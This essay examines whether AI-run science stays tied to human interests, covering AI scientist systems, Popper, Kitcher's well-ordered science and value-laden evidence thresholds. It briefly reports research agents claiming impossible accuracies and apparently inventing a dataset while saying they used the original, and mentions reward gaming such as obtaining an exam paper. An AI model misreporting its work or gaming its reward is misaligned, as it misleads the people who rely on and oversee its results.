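# Whether science stays tied to human interests when AI produces its findings

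## What is asked of science, and what AI systems now do in it

Science is the organised effort to find out how the world works by proposing explanations and checking them. Until recently, people did nearly all of the proposing and most of the checking, with the help of instruments and computers. Over the past few years, companies and universities have built AI systems that search the literature, suggest hypotheses, plan and run experiments, analyse data and write up results. Some of these systems now do several of these steps in a row. *AI-run research* means research in which AI systems carry out most of the steps from hypothesis to written result, regardless of who set the goal.

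People worry that findings produced by AI will be wrong, or that they will be right but of little use to anybody. These two worries have different remedies, so it helps to separate them before looking at the systems.

### Accurate science and useful science

*Truth-tracking* means that the claims a research process accepts tend to be true and that its errors tend to be found and discarded. *Responsiveness* is how well what science studies and delivers matches what people need and value.

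Two hypothetical automated laboratories have the same robots and the same kind of test. Each screens 10,000 compounds, of which 100 really work. The test flags 90% of the compounds that work and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, so a single pass gives 90 true hits and 99 false ones. Because so many of the hits are false, each laboratory retests everything it flagged. If the errors in the two passes are independent, 81 true hits and about one false one remain, so roughly 99% of the hits each laboratory reports are correct.

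Suppose a cosmetics company pays one laboratory to look for hair-loss drugs, and a health charity pays the other to look for drugs against sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that kills people in sub-Saharan Africa. The accuracy calculation doesn't take the disease into account. If the charity runs out of money and its laboratory switches to hair-loss work, accuracy stays at 99%, but the search for sleeping-sickness drugs stops. An auditor with access to every test record would find nothing wrong. People with hair loss are entitled to want treatment, but what the two laboratories work on depends on what customers can pay, which is a bad proxy for how much they need.

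A laboratory can also fail in the opposite way, by asking a good question and getting mostly wrong answers. Suppose a third laboratory has the sleeping-sickness brief but uses a sloppy test that wrongly flags 20% of useless compounds, and skips the repeat. It reports 2,070 compounds as effective, but only 90 of them, about one in 23, work.

Something close to the hair-loss case has happened with one drug that had both a medical and a cosmetic use. *New Drugs for Human African Trypanosomiasis* explains that sleeping sickness begins in the blood and later invades the brain, and that the West and Central African form takes years to kill. In 1990 the US drug regulator approved eflornithine for the late stage of that form. The manufacturer stopped production in 1995, according to *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*, or in 1999, according to *The Death and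 Life of the Resurrection Drug*. In 2000 Bristol-Myers Squibb marketed eflornithine in a cream that removes facial hair. Around that time doctors suspected 300,000 cases of sleeping sickness in 19 countries. According to *Sleeping Sickness at the Crossroads*, late-stage patients received melarsoprol instead of eflornithine. Melarsoprol is an arsenic-based drug, given in painful injections over about 35 days in hospital, and as many as 2 to 10% of patients died during treatment. Campaigners led by Médecins Sans Frontières helped pressure the company that by then owned eflornithine into an agreement with the World Health Organization to donate it.

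A better experiment would not have prevented this, because the drug's efficacy was not in dispute. The episode differs from the imagined laboratories in that eflornithine already existed, so the failure was in making and delivering it. Responsiveness therefore has to cover what science delivers as well as what it studies.

### Whose interests

"Human interests" can mean the interests of different people. Scientists want interesting problems, credit and job security. Companies that fund research want a return, while governments that fund it might want a vaccine or a weapon. The public wants health, safety and affordable goods, and many people also want knowledge for its own sake. Interests also differ within the public. The eflornithine cream benefited its maker and the customers who could afford it, but it did nothing for patients with late-stage sleeping sickness.

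Responsiveness, as defined above, concerns people at large. A *research agenda*, the set of questions that a field, funder or company pays to have studied, can therefore please both its scientists and its funders and still be unresponsive. Automation makes this issue more acute because an automated laboratory needs an explicit *objective*, which reflects somebody's interests. The objective is a score the laboratory is set up to raise, such as chemical yield, revenue or years of life saved.

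### Five steps of research

Research can be divided into five steps: choosing a question, testing an answer, judging the result, understanding it and using it. Real projects repeat and skip steps, but the division makes it possible to ask who does each one.

Scientists have mostly chosen the questions, within the limits of what funders and employers would pay for. Scientists and technicians ran the tests, increasingly with machines. Other researchers in the same field judged whether a finding was sound and whether it was worth having. Formal peer review is the best-known form of this *peer judgement*. Communities, more than individuals, have understood the results, in the sense that their members can explain a result, contest it, rebuild it and teach others to do so. Doctors, engineers, companies, regulators and patients used the findings.

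Truth-tracking depends mainly on testing and judging, and responsiveness mainly on which questions people choose and what they do with the answers. The place of understanding is disputed, since it could plausibly matter to both.

### What developers mean by "AI scientist"

The phrase "AI scientist" appears in nearly all of the recent coverage, but it refers to very different systems. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (January 2026), companies use it for bundles of large language models that review literature, devise hypotheses, conduct experiments, analyse data and produce findings "with varying degrees of autonomy". Its examples include Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute, and Robin and Kosmos, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, uses the phrase as a product name. In many of these systems, an "experiment"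 is a computer program and involves no physical laboratory.

Ross King, who helped build the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) for a narrower use of "AI scientist". He would apply the term only to a system that generates hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, interprets the results and revises its theories, with a stated degree of autonomy. A program that predicts protein shapes doesn't qualify, however valuable its predictions, and being able to write a paper isn't enough to qualify a language model. He also distinguishes AI scientists from self-driving laboratories, which run a *closed loop* (choose an experiment, run it, update the predictions, repeat) and may do so without an explicit hypothesis.

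King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, people fix the question and the set of possible experiments, and the system runs a closed loop within them. At level 4, it formulates its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain, while people supply the high-level goals, the resources and the ethical limits. At level 5, it identifies important problems unaided. The grades measure how little people intervene, and King adds that a level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work.

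### How much of each step AI systems do in 2026

A chemistry project from the first half of the year gives the clearest view of what AI systems now do in science, because OpenAI listed what people did. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5.4 to Maria, a chemistry AI from Molecule.one that controls a laboratory for very small-scale reactions. The system raised the average yield of the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen, from 16.6% to 25.2% for a class of molecules common in medicines. The whole process took three months.

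| Step | What the AI systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Generated and ranked thousands of proposals; singled out primary sulfonamides as the target and mild oxidants as the remedy | Set the goal of improving one of several reaction types; wrote the prompts; picked four of the top-ranked proposals |
| Test | Wrote detailed laboratory instructions, ran 10,080 reactions and proposed the second round | Corrected the plans, ruling out one solvent; helped prepare reagents and supplies |
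| Judge | Analysed the raw data | Repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of ingredients, with higher yields for 11; four outside chemists reviewed the preprint |
| Understand | Suggested the hypothesis and follow-up hypotheses | Have still to work out the mechanism in detail |
| Use | None reported | Have still to reproduce the result independently and find out how useful it is |

People chose the project's field, chemistry, and its general aim of improving reactions. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said in R&D World that scientists wrote the prompts and that GPT-5.4 proposed the specific topic and the hypothesis. The model therefore helped choose the question, but it worked within limits set by chemists, who then filtered its proposals.

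In a follow-up in the autumn, the division of work between chemists and AI shifted slightly. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a month-long project that used Google's model Gemini 4 Argon in place of GPT-5.4. The researchers asked for promising reagents for a new reaction and for a procedure that fits in one container. Within three days the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks through a carbon–carbon bond, and gave a detailed plan. Chemists adjusted the plan and the robots ran 384 experiments, but the nitrogen mostly stayed in place. Chemists then worked out that the cause was an incompatibility between two ingredients present in nearly all of the experiments, which neither they nor the AI had spotted beforehand. After an ingredient was changed, the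 reaction worked in 37 of 96 attempts, and then in six of seven one-container runs.

Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* sums up that month by crediting Gemini and Maria with having "conceived and validated" the process. It leaves out the chemists who found the fault, which illustrates why company headlines are a poor guide to who did what. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing the whole connected system, including human decisions and actions, so that a platform's label can't hide who is responsible for the objective, for recovery when something breaks and for confirming the claim.

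Outside chemistry, the pattern for choosing questions is much the same. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own AI research and development, and that no measured subset of that work runs fully autonomously; *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reproduces both figures. These are the company's ratings of its own product. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine contributors to a mathematics and search model likewise rated AI autonomy in 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level four. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm was rated level two and never above three, the level at which consequential decisions still need human approval. No task reached level five, where the AI would also identify the research objectives.

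*Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (2026) reports that AI agents can now take a study in computational chemistry, where the experiments are calculations, from the idea to the written paper. They do not yet run campaigns of several linked studies, let alone set their own agenda. The paper adds that its own team is working on this and that public reports lag behind the leading laboratories. King judges that, in the field as a whole, present systems usually work in domains that people chose and rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

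Machines have taken over testing more than any other step, though unevenly. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated the robot Eve with large language models and automated reasoning. The upgraded robot identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with minimal human intervention, according to the university's own announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). Biomedicine in general is further behind. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal there, because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a computer can often check a candidate answer at almost no cost.

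Some systems review their own papers automatically, but people still largely do the judging that counts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement. There are practical reasons to keep people at this step. Undark reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two research agents, in work that had not yet been peer reviewed. One agent claimed accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100% on data to which the team had deliberately added noise, which made such scores impossible. Both agents seem at times to have invented a dataset and then stated in the report that they had used the original.

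There is less evidence on understanding, partly because few developers measure it. The Gemini project's researchers reported that the AI misread some of the papers it cited. In the Chan–Lam work, by contrast, lab experiments confirmed the yields, but chemists cannot yet fully explain why the additive works.

Some findings with an AI contribution have advanced well toward practical use. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites the drug company Recursion, whose platform helped identify a candidate treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disorder that brings a high risk of bowel cancer. The candidate has reached early and mid-stage clinical trials. Trials need patients who agree to take part, and a regulator has to approve the drug before a company can sell it. Jedlička argues more broadly that the scientist's role in the most automated projects can shrink largely to defining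 the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. The chemistry projects mostly fit that description if supervision includes finding out why 384 experiments went wrong.

### Five views of the tie

If machines take over more of these steps, it matters which steps have kept science tied to human interests. Five views on this are worth taking seriously. They are partly compatible, and many people hold more than one, but they lead to different conclusions about what to hand over.

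- Experiment is the tie, because the world corrects false claims whoever makes them.
- People must choose the questions, since only accountable people can decide which findings matter and what they mean for human ends.
- Findings serve people only after other researchers have criticised them, for their worth as well as their soundness.
- A result belongs to humanity only if some community of people can explain it, contest it and rebuild it.
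- Science has served people partly because it could not run without them, and a science that no longer needs scientists would lose that safeguard; this is the claim of *implicit alignment*.

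## The view that experiment keeps science honest whoever runs it

Physicists often repeat a rule for doing science: guess a law, work out its consequences, and compare them with experiment. If they disagree, the guess is wrong. The rule doesn't mention who makes the guess, and people who think experiment ties science to the world consider that omission important. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) quotes the rule and adds that willingness to be proved wrong by nature sets scientific reasoning apart from other structured reasoning. But the paper opposes autonomous AI scientists and argues that people should keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, running the experiments or interpreting the results. People who hold the experimental view accept the rule but see no need for this restriction, because they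 think a system can start out badly wrong as long as its claims must then pass a test it can't rig.

Some companies have built their plans on this idea. Periodic Labs, which is developing automated laboratories for materials research, said in its launch statement that intelligence alone is not enough, because new knowledge appears when ideas are found to be consistent with reality. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) reproduces the statement. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in the company, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. Here, the AI would predict a material's properties, robots would make the material, and the reward would depend on how well the prediction matched the measurements.

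### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper (1968) gave the deeper argument in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, long before anyone built such a laboratory. He distinguished three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. He placed scientific knowledge in the third. "I know that snow is white" reports something about a person, whereas "snow is white" is true or false whatever anyone believes. Popper thought philosophers had given far too much attention to "I know" sentences.

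Popper defended the third world's independence with two thought experiments. In one, all machines and tools are gone, along with everybody's memory of how to use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. Civilisation eventually recovers. In the other, the libraries are gone too, and recovery takes many millennia. People's minds are in the same state in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the books contain.

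Popper even allowed for books without authors. A computer could print tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places, libraries could shelve them, and perhaps nobody would look at most of the figures. Each figure would still be objective knowledge in his sense. A database that a robot fills with measurements overnight is not very different.

On Popper's account, such knowledge grows by a repeated cycle. Someone starts with a problem, proposes a tentative theory, eliminates errors from it through critical discussion or experimental tests, and arrives at new problems that nobody planned. Popper compared this with natural selection, except that scientists can abandon a false theory and survive, whereas an animal dies with its false beliefs. The source of a theory therefore matters very little. *A Pocket Popper*, in the London Review of Books, summarises his view that theories may come from dreams,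 jokes or tea leaves, so long as people criticise them and can reject them as false.

Popper attached conditions that complicate his support for this view. He required that somebody should be able, in principle, to grasp the contents of a book. He regarded the third world as a human product, like a spider's web, but with consequences its makers never intended. He also held that all observation involves theory, which others can use to argue that a person must interpret every experiment. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that he never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role he gave to the person who criticises it.

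The experimental view can survive these points if criticism is something a machine could do, and Popper's text doesn't settle that. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) says that current AI can't do it, because it calculates without offering explanations. This part of the objection is out of date, since GPT-5.4 proposed a hypothesis in the Chan–Lam project, though chemists have yet to work out the mechanism. The paper also points out that AI relies on the ideas about probability that Popper rejected. That objection is harder to dismiss, because a closed loop works largely by calculating probabilities.

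### Aims that a machine could have

Experiment can test only the claims that someone or something chooses to make. A fully autonomous scientist would need a reason to investigate one question rather than another, and people usually explain these choices by human feelings such as curiosity. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Krenn and Champion, a physicist and a philosopher, propose to define curiosity, surprise, interest, novelty, creativity and understanding in computable terms that apply equally to people and machines.

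Curiosity shows how this might work. In many computer games an agent has to take a long series of actions before it scores anything, so it can learn little from the score about what to do next. Researchers have instead rewarded agents for actions whose consequences the agents couldn't predict well. These agents learned to play many games without using the score. Surprise also has a computable version, Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes a system's beliefs. Krenn and Champion accept that these quantities fall short of the human emotions and ask whether better versions exist.

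Their own research gives the experimental view some support. With two colleagues, Krenn used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, the instruments that pick up tiny distortions of space from colliding stars. The search found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than existing ones. Tools that don't depend on the search algorithm can check the calculations. The team spent half a year on the designs and still couldn't say why they worked. So a design can be correct without people understanding why it works, at least on paper, because the extra sensitivity is so far theoretical.

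An older experiment they describe poses more of a problem for anyone hoping to do without people. IBM's Chef Watson, a program that invented recipes, looked for dishes that were both novel and pleasant. It could calculate novelty without asking anybody, by applying Bayesian surprise to a large collection of existing recipes, but to estimate pleasantness it needed data on the flavours that human tasters had liked.

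### A closed loop, step by step

Suppose an automated laboratory is looking for compounds that work against some disease. It first predicts how likely each compound is to work, giving compound X a probability of 0.5 and compound Y a probability of 0.95.

If the aim is to learn as much as possible, the system should then test X, because its prediction about Y is already fairly certain. In information theory, a fifty-fifty question carries one bit of uncertainty. With a test that is positive for 90% of compounds that work and 20% of those that don't, testing X would remove about 0.40 bits on average and testing Y about 0.09. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) applies a similar idea by using language models to generate a varied set of competing hypotheses, then picking the experiments that best separate them. The paper reports that this recovered the right mechanism more often, and with fewer queries,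 than earlier methods did on three benchmarks, two of which the team built itself.

Next the robots run the test on X, and it comes out positive. To update the prediction, imagine 100 compounds like X. Fifty work, and 45 of those test positive. Fifty don't work, and 10 of those test positive as well. Of the 55 positives, 45 work, so the probability for X rises from 0.5 to about 0.82:

P(works | positive) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

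A negative result would have reduced the probability of X to about 0.11. The system then returns to its list with the updated probability and chooses again. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, a second positive raises the probability to 0.95, while a negative would lower it to 0.36. The Bayesian surprise is 0.32 bits for the first positive and only 0.12 for the second, so a system that seeks surprise would soon turn from X to other items on its list.

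The view is most convincing when experiments correct an overconfident prediction. Suppose a language model trained on too many enthusiastic papers gives a 90% probability that a compound works, when it does nothing. Two negative results lower that probability to about 12%. The arithmetic is the same for an overconfident professor, and the robot's measurement doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

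Popper would have disliked the figure of 0.82 because it looks very much like a degree of belief, and by 1968 he had spent 33 years arguing against treating probabilities that way. The count of 100 compounds partly answers this objection, since in a library where half the compounds work, 45 out of 55 is a frequency. Without such a library, the starting figure of 0.5 is a guess. Repeated testing makes the guess matter less and less, and the loop still eliminates failures, which is what Popper cared about most.

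### Factual errors that the loop can miss

The update above assumes that the test behaves as described and that one of the possibilities on the list is true. Say the laboratory tests a compound 20 times and gets 10 positives. A compound that works should give about 18, and one that doesn't should give about 4. Because the formula allows only these two possibilities, it gives a probability of more than 99% that the compound doesn't work. A sensible technician would instead suspect the test, because a compound that doesn't work would give 10 or more positives less than 0.3% of the time, and one that works would almost never give so few.

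*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) identifies this as a general gap. Standard methods for choosing experiments assume that the truth lies among the hypotheses under consideration. The paper proposes that an AI scientist should be able to send an auditable signal to stop and escalate when none of its hypotheses is adequate. People often choose the initial hypotheses. For example, *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that designs online experiments on human behaviour, collects the data and revises its theories. Its users supply the task, the range of permitted experiments and models, and the starting theories.

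Language models could also make the list of hypotheses too narrow. The position paper that argues that people should keep one of the four jobs reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two fields of natural science. An experiment can't reject a wrong idea in favour of one that no model has proposed.

People who hold the experimental view can accept all this and still keep their main claim, because the remedy is more experiment, with a different test, a wider set of hypotheses, or an alarm for results that fit none of them. How often real automated laboratories catch their mistakes is an empirical question. In principle, though, some measurement could detect a factual error, which isn't true of a badly chosen objective.

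### Why the data don't choose the objective

The laboratory now has money to develop one of two compounds. Compound A works for disease 1 with probability 0.6, and compound B works for disease 2 with probability 0.3. Disease 1 is common among people who can pay, but a drug for it would add little to their lives. A drug for disease 2 would bring in little money but save many years of life. The units below are arbitrary.

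| | Compound A | Compound B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it works | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Revenue if it works | 10 | 1 |
| Expected revenue | 6 | 0.3 |
| Years of life gained if it works | 1 | 10 |
| Expected years of life | 0.6 | 3 |

A system that maximises revenue picks A by 20 to 1, while one that maximises years of life picks B by 5 to 1. Both use the same data and probabilities, and neither has made a scientific mistake.

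Further experiments do affect the choice. If A fails the test twice, its probability falls to about 0.02 and its expected revenue to 0.23, which is below B's 0.3, so the revenue system switches to B, but only because A's expected revenue has fallen. If instead B passed every test and its probability rose to 1, its expected revenue would be 1, against 6 for A, so no result about B alone could make the revenue system develop it. The measurements change the first row of the table but not the revenue and years-of-life weights, which stay as whoever wrote the objective set them.

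A partial exception is that experiment can correct objectives that stand in for another goal, as many do. A company might score drugs by how much they lower a marker in the blood because it hopes this will prevent deaths. A trial can then show that a drug lowers the marker without preventing deaths. This gives the company a reason to reconsider its objective, but only because it already wanted fewer deaths. If it only wanted to sell a drug that lowers the marker, the same trial would give it no reason to change its objective.

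Several groups have tried to make choosing the objective part of the automated loop. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) notes that a system could optimise its own objective against a higher one, but that the difficulty of specifying the goal and preventing the system from gaming it would then move to the higher objective. Its method generates many objectives and combines them by a vote weighted by how they correlate. That may well help when all of them are rough measures of the same thing, such as how good a puzzle solution is. It looks less promising for A and B, because if the weighting favours objectives that agree with each other, revenue, profit and market share would easily outvote years of life.

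*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that a fully autonomous process needs an objective for discovery itself, and suggests rewarding "interestingness", which would include novelty, simple explanations and principles that transfer to other tasks. These are reasonable goals for a science of the mind, but a finding could meet all of them without helping anybody. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), about a system that does research on robot navigation, argues that the metric being optimised can't settle which directions to pursue or abandon. It says that without outside guidance, such systems tend to make small refinements to whatever currently scores best. Its remedy is to have the system consult a stored record of one researcher's taste whenever it has to choose a direction.

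Popper's cycle has the same gap. It begins with a problem, and he says that theories can be compared only in relation to existing problems. The knowledge in his computer-printed books may be "true or false, useful or useless", but error elimination tests only whether it is true. Though interested in autonomous science, Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting its broad directions, partly for this reason. They write that those decisions involve societal goals, ethics and collective needs as well as science, and warn that a misaligned objective could leave parts of science unexplored. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* proposes a similar compromise, in which systems run the research loop at machine speed but stay tied to people's priorities.

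### Use as a second test

People who trust experiment have a good reply to the case of A and B. Findings are also tested in use, when people see whether a thing does what they want from it. Doctors stop prescribing treatments that don't help, engineers stop buying machines that break, and farmers go back to the old seed if the new one fails. If AI-run research kept producing useless results, users would drop them and the research would lose its funding.

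The reply is correct in many cases. It works when the people who bear the consequences can see them soon, can tell what caused them, and can switch to an alternative. If a painkiller doesn't stop pain, patients will stop taking it within a week. They will do so whether or not an AI invented the drug or anyone understands it, and no committee has to decide what they ought to value.

Some researchers want to build this check into the AI systems themselves. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton in which a user might ask for help learning Spanish, and the system would take the user's exam results as its reward, adjusted over time by the user's satisfaction. The post argues that this does not settle what the system would aim at. Exam results rise if the student learns Spanish, but also if the system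 gets hold of the exam paper, and a satisfied user may not notice the difference until they need to speak the language.

The reply fails altogether when there is no buyer. If nobody develops B, no patient can try it, and the sales records will show excellent results for A and nothing for disease 2. Even a proven drug can drop out this way. Eflornithine fell out of use for sleeping sickness while a worse treatment remained, because the people who needed eflornithine couldn't pay for it.

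Slow harm gets past users for a different reason. A drug might relieve joint pain within the hour but raise the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. Patients would notice the relief, but neither they nor their doctors could notice the added risk. A doctor who treats 50 of them would expect to see one heart attack every 16 months instead of one every two years. In a year-long trial with 10,000 patients on each side, there would be about 150 heart attacks against 100, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. So experiment can catch slow harm, but someone has to decide that heart attacks are worth a trial of 20,000 people, and a seller whose objective is revenue has little reason to pay for one.

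Finally, the users of a finding need not be people. When an AI system discovers a faster way to train AI models, the first user is another training run. The method survives if it works, but that is little evidence that the resulting model does anyone any good. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue that AI's outputs matter only insofar as evidence disciplines them. Yet they also want institutions to govern the recursion in which knowledge produced by AI feeds into the next systems, which produce more of it. People can still refuse the products at the end of that chain if they are the buyers. If an automated mine bought its drills from an automated factory, it would stop ordering the ones that broke, and the drills would get better. But the people living downstream of the mine don't buy drills, so what happens to their water would not affect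 which ones the factory made.

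## The view that people must choose the questions

Measurement could not decide between compound A, which would earn more money, and compound B, which would save more years of life. People who think human choice ties science to human interests consider that case typical. They think someone always has to decide which questions matter and what the answers mean for human ends, and that it should be people who can be held to account. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, call this condition *human direction*.

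The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed the best-known argument for this view in two books, *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). He points out that there are endlessly many truths. A robot could weigh every pebble on a beach to ten decimal places and record the weights in a table. Every entry would be true, and Popper would have called the table objective knowledge, but hardly anybody would want it, except perhaps an engineer who needed to know how fast the pebbles wear down. Scientists therefore can't decide where to start just by aiming to find truths. They look for significant truths, and for Kitcher significance depends on what people want to do and what they are curious about. According to *Science and the Common Good* (2002), his main departure from his earlier views was to give up the idea of a single standard of significance.

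### Kitcher's ideal conversation

If significance depends on people's interests, someone has to decide whose interests count. According to a review in American Scientist, Kitcher rejects three answers. Under what he calls internal elitism, scientists decide alone. Under external elitism, which is roughly the current arrangement, they decide together with whoever has the money. Under vulgar democracy, a majority of citizens decides, which risks "a tyranny of the ignorant".

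His alternative is *well-ordered science*, which pursues the questions that informed people would agree on after deliberating together. The 2001 version, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* reviews, works roughly like this:

1. Deliberators who represent the different perspectives in a society start from their own preferences. Scientists explain what each line of research might reveal or make possible, the deliberators learn what the others need, and they revise their preferences.
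2. They draw up a joint list of the outcomes they want and how much they want each one.
3. Experts estimate the odds that a given way of spending money would produce those outcomes.
4. An arbitrator combines the odds with the list and draws up possible research agendas for different budgets.
5. The deliberators choose an agenda, by a vote if they can't agree.

Suppose 90 of 100 deliberators live where disease 1 is common, so at first they want compound A. An immediate vote would fund A. But if they hear from patients with each disease and agree that a year of life counts equally whoever lives it, they will put B first, because it is expected to save more years of life. The experts supply the odds but have no special say over what a year of life is worth. In *Science in a Democratic Society*, a review of Kitcher's 2011 book, Brown explains that Kitcher wants people to defer to experts on facts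 but thinks that nobody is an expert on value judgements.

The 90 might also listen politely and vote for A anyway, which is why critics worry that the procedure gives too much to majorities. The 2011 book sets a stricter standard, an imagined conversation among all humans, present and future, in which they engage fully with one another and aim to give everyone a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. Ninety people who ignore the other ten don't meet that standard.

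The 2011 standard also covers people abroad. The 2001 definition, quoted in Concept Cartography's *well-ordered science*, requires science to "satisfy the preferences of the citizens in the society in which it is practiced". Read literally, it would let a rich country ignore sleeping sickness, because the patients live elsewhere. The 2011 definition, quoted by Jung, Kaiser and Seide, requires a conversation "embodying all human points of view".

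This protection makes the ideal even harder to realise, since nobody can talk to future generations. Kitcher answers that the conversation doesn't have to take place. A research agenda is well-ordered if it matches what the conversation would have produced, however people arrived at the agenda. Critics reply that nobody can know what the conversation would have produced, so real agendas can't be measured against the ideal. They seem right about fine distinctions, such as how to split a budget between cosmology and materials science, but wrong about gross failures. It is hard to imagine informed people who cared equally about everyone agreeing to let sleeping-sickness patients go without eflornithine.

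Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither Kitcher's arguments nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify measuring science against an imagined agreement. At least one familiar argument for democracy does fail here. People often defend voting by saying that it gives citizens some power over decisions that affect them, and an imagined agreement gives them none.

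The ideal could also put basic research at a disadvantage. Taxpayers with sick relatives might see little point in cosmology or palaeontology, a worry that Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2002) takes up. Kitcher replies that curiosity is a human interest too, so knowledge can be significant without being useful. Brown calls the appeal to "natural curiosity" notoriously problematic, and the 2011 book relies on it less. Step 3 raises a more practical difficulty. Experts can't give sensible odds for research whose results nobody can foresee, so a procedure that needs odds will favour work with predictable benefits. The deliberators could set aside part of the budget for unpredictable work and let scientists divide it. That would protect a good deal of basic research, but the scientists' own preferences would then settle that part of the agenda.

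### How much evidence is enough

A second argument holds that human values affect whether an experiment has answered a question, as well as which question people choose. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

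A simple rule makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of wrongly accepting it and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is cheaper when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose patients would have to give up a treatment that already works in order to take compound X from the automated laboratory. Wrongly accepting X might then be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so the probability threshold for accepting it is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. After one positive test, the probability that X works was 0.82. Accepting it then has an expected loss of about 1.64, against 0.82 for rejecting it, so the laboratory should not accept it yet. A second positive test raises the probability to 0.95, and accepting X then has the lower expected loss, at 0.42 against 0.95.

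Now suppose that X is harmless and the disease has no treatment, so that missing a drug that works is nine times as bad as accepting a useless one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning* also works through this case, in which the threshold falls to 0.1. X would pass before any test, at its starting probability of 0.5, and would still pass after one negative result lowered that probability to 0.11.

How bad each error is also depends on who is judging. The company that owns X might consider the lawsuits from wrongly accepting it about as bad as the sales lost from wrongly rejecting it, which gives a threshold of 0.5. With the same robot and the same data, the company would announce after one positive test that X works, while patients who could lose an existing treatment would say that nobody knows yet.

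Even the two laboratories that screened 10,000 compounds made a choice of this kind. They retested every hit, which eliminated 98 of the 99 false ones but also nine of the 90 compounds that really worked. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a drug.

The full version of the rule uses the difference between the cost of being wrong and the cost of being right, because a correct diagnosis can be expensive too. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) cites 1991 estimates for lead poisoning in the United States. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, and a missed case cost $1,798 more than a detected one. Under the rule, doctors should treat a test as positive once the probability of poisoning passes about 5.5%.

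Such figures contain somebody's values, though they can look like facts about medicine. Kaivanto and Steel also describe a 1971 tuberculosis estimate that treated a missed case as about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The researcher based the ratio on physicians' attitudes. The list of things to value included the benefit to the patient and to society, but also the physician's self-esteem, reputation and professional fee.

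Scientists often avoid the calculation by using a convention. Many fields accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Kaivanto and Steel show that this cut-off minimises expected loss only for particular combinations of how bad each kind of error is, how accurate the test is and how often hypotheses of that kind are true. So a laboratory that programs 5% into its robots acts as if one of those combinations held, even if nobody chose it.

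### Leaving the threshold to someone else

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This objection fits automated laboratories fairly well. A closed-loop system already calculates probabilities, so it could report a probability of 0.82 for X and let patients, doctors and regulators each apply their own threshold. If that worked, values would stay outside the testing step.

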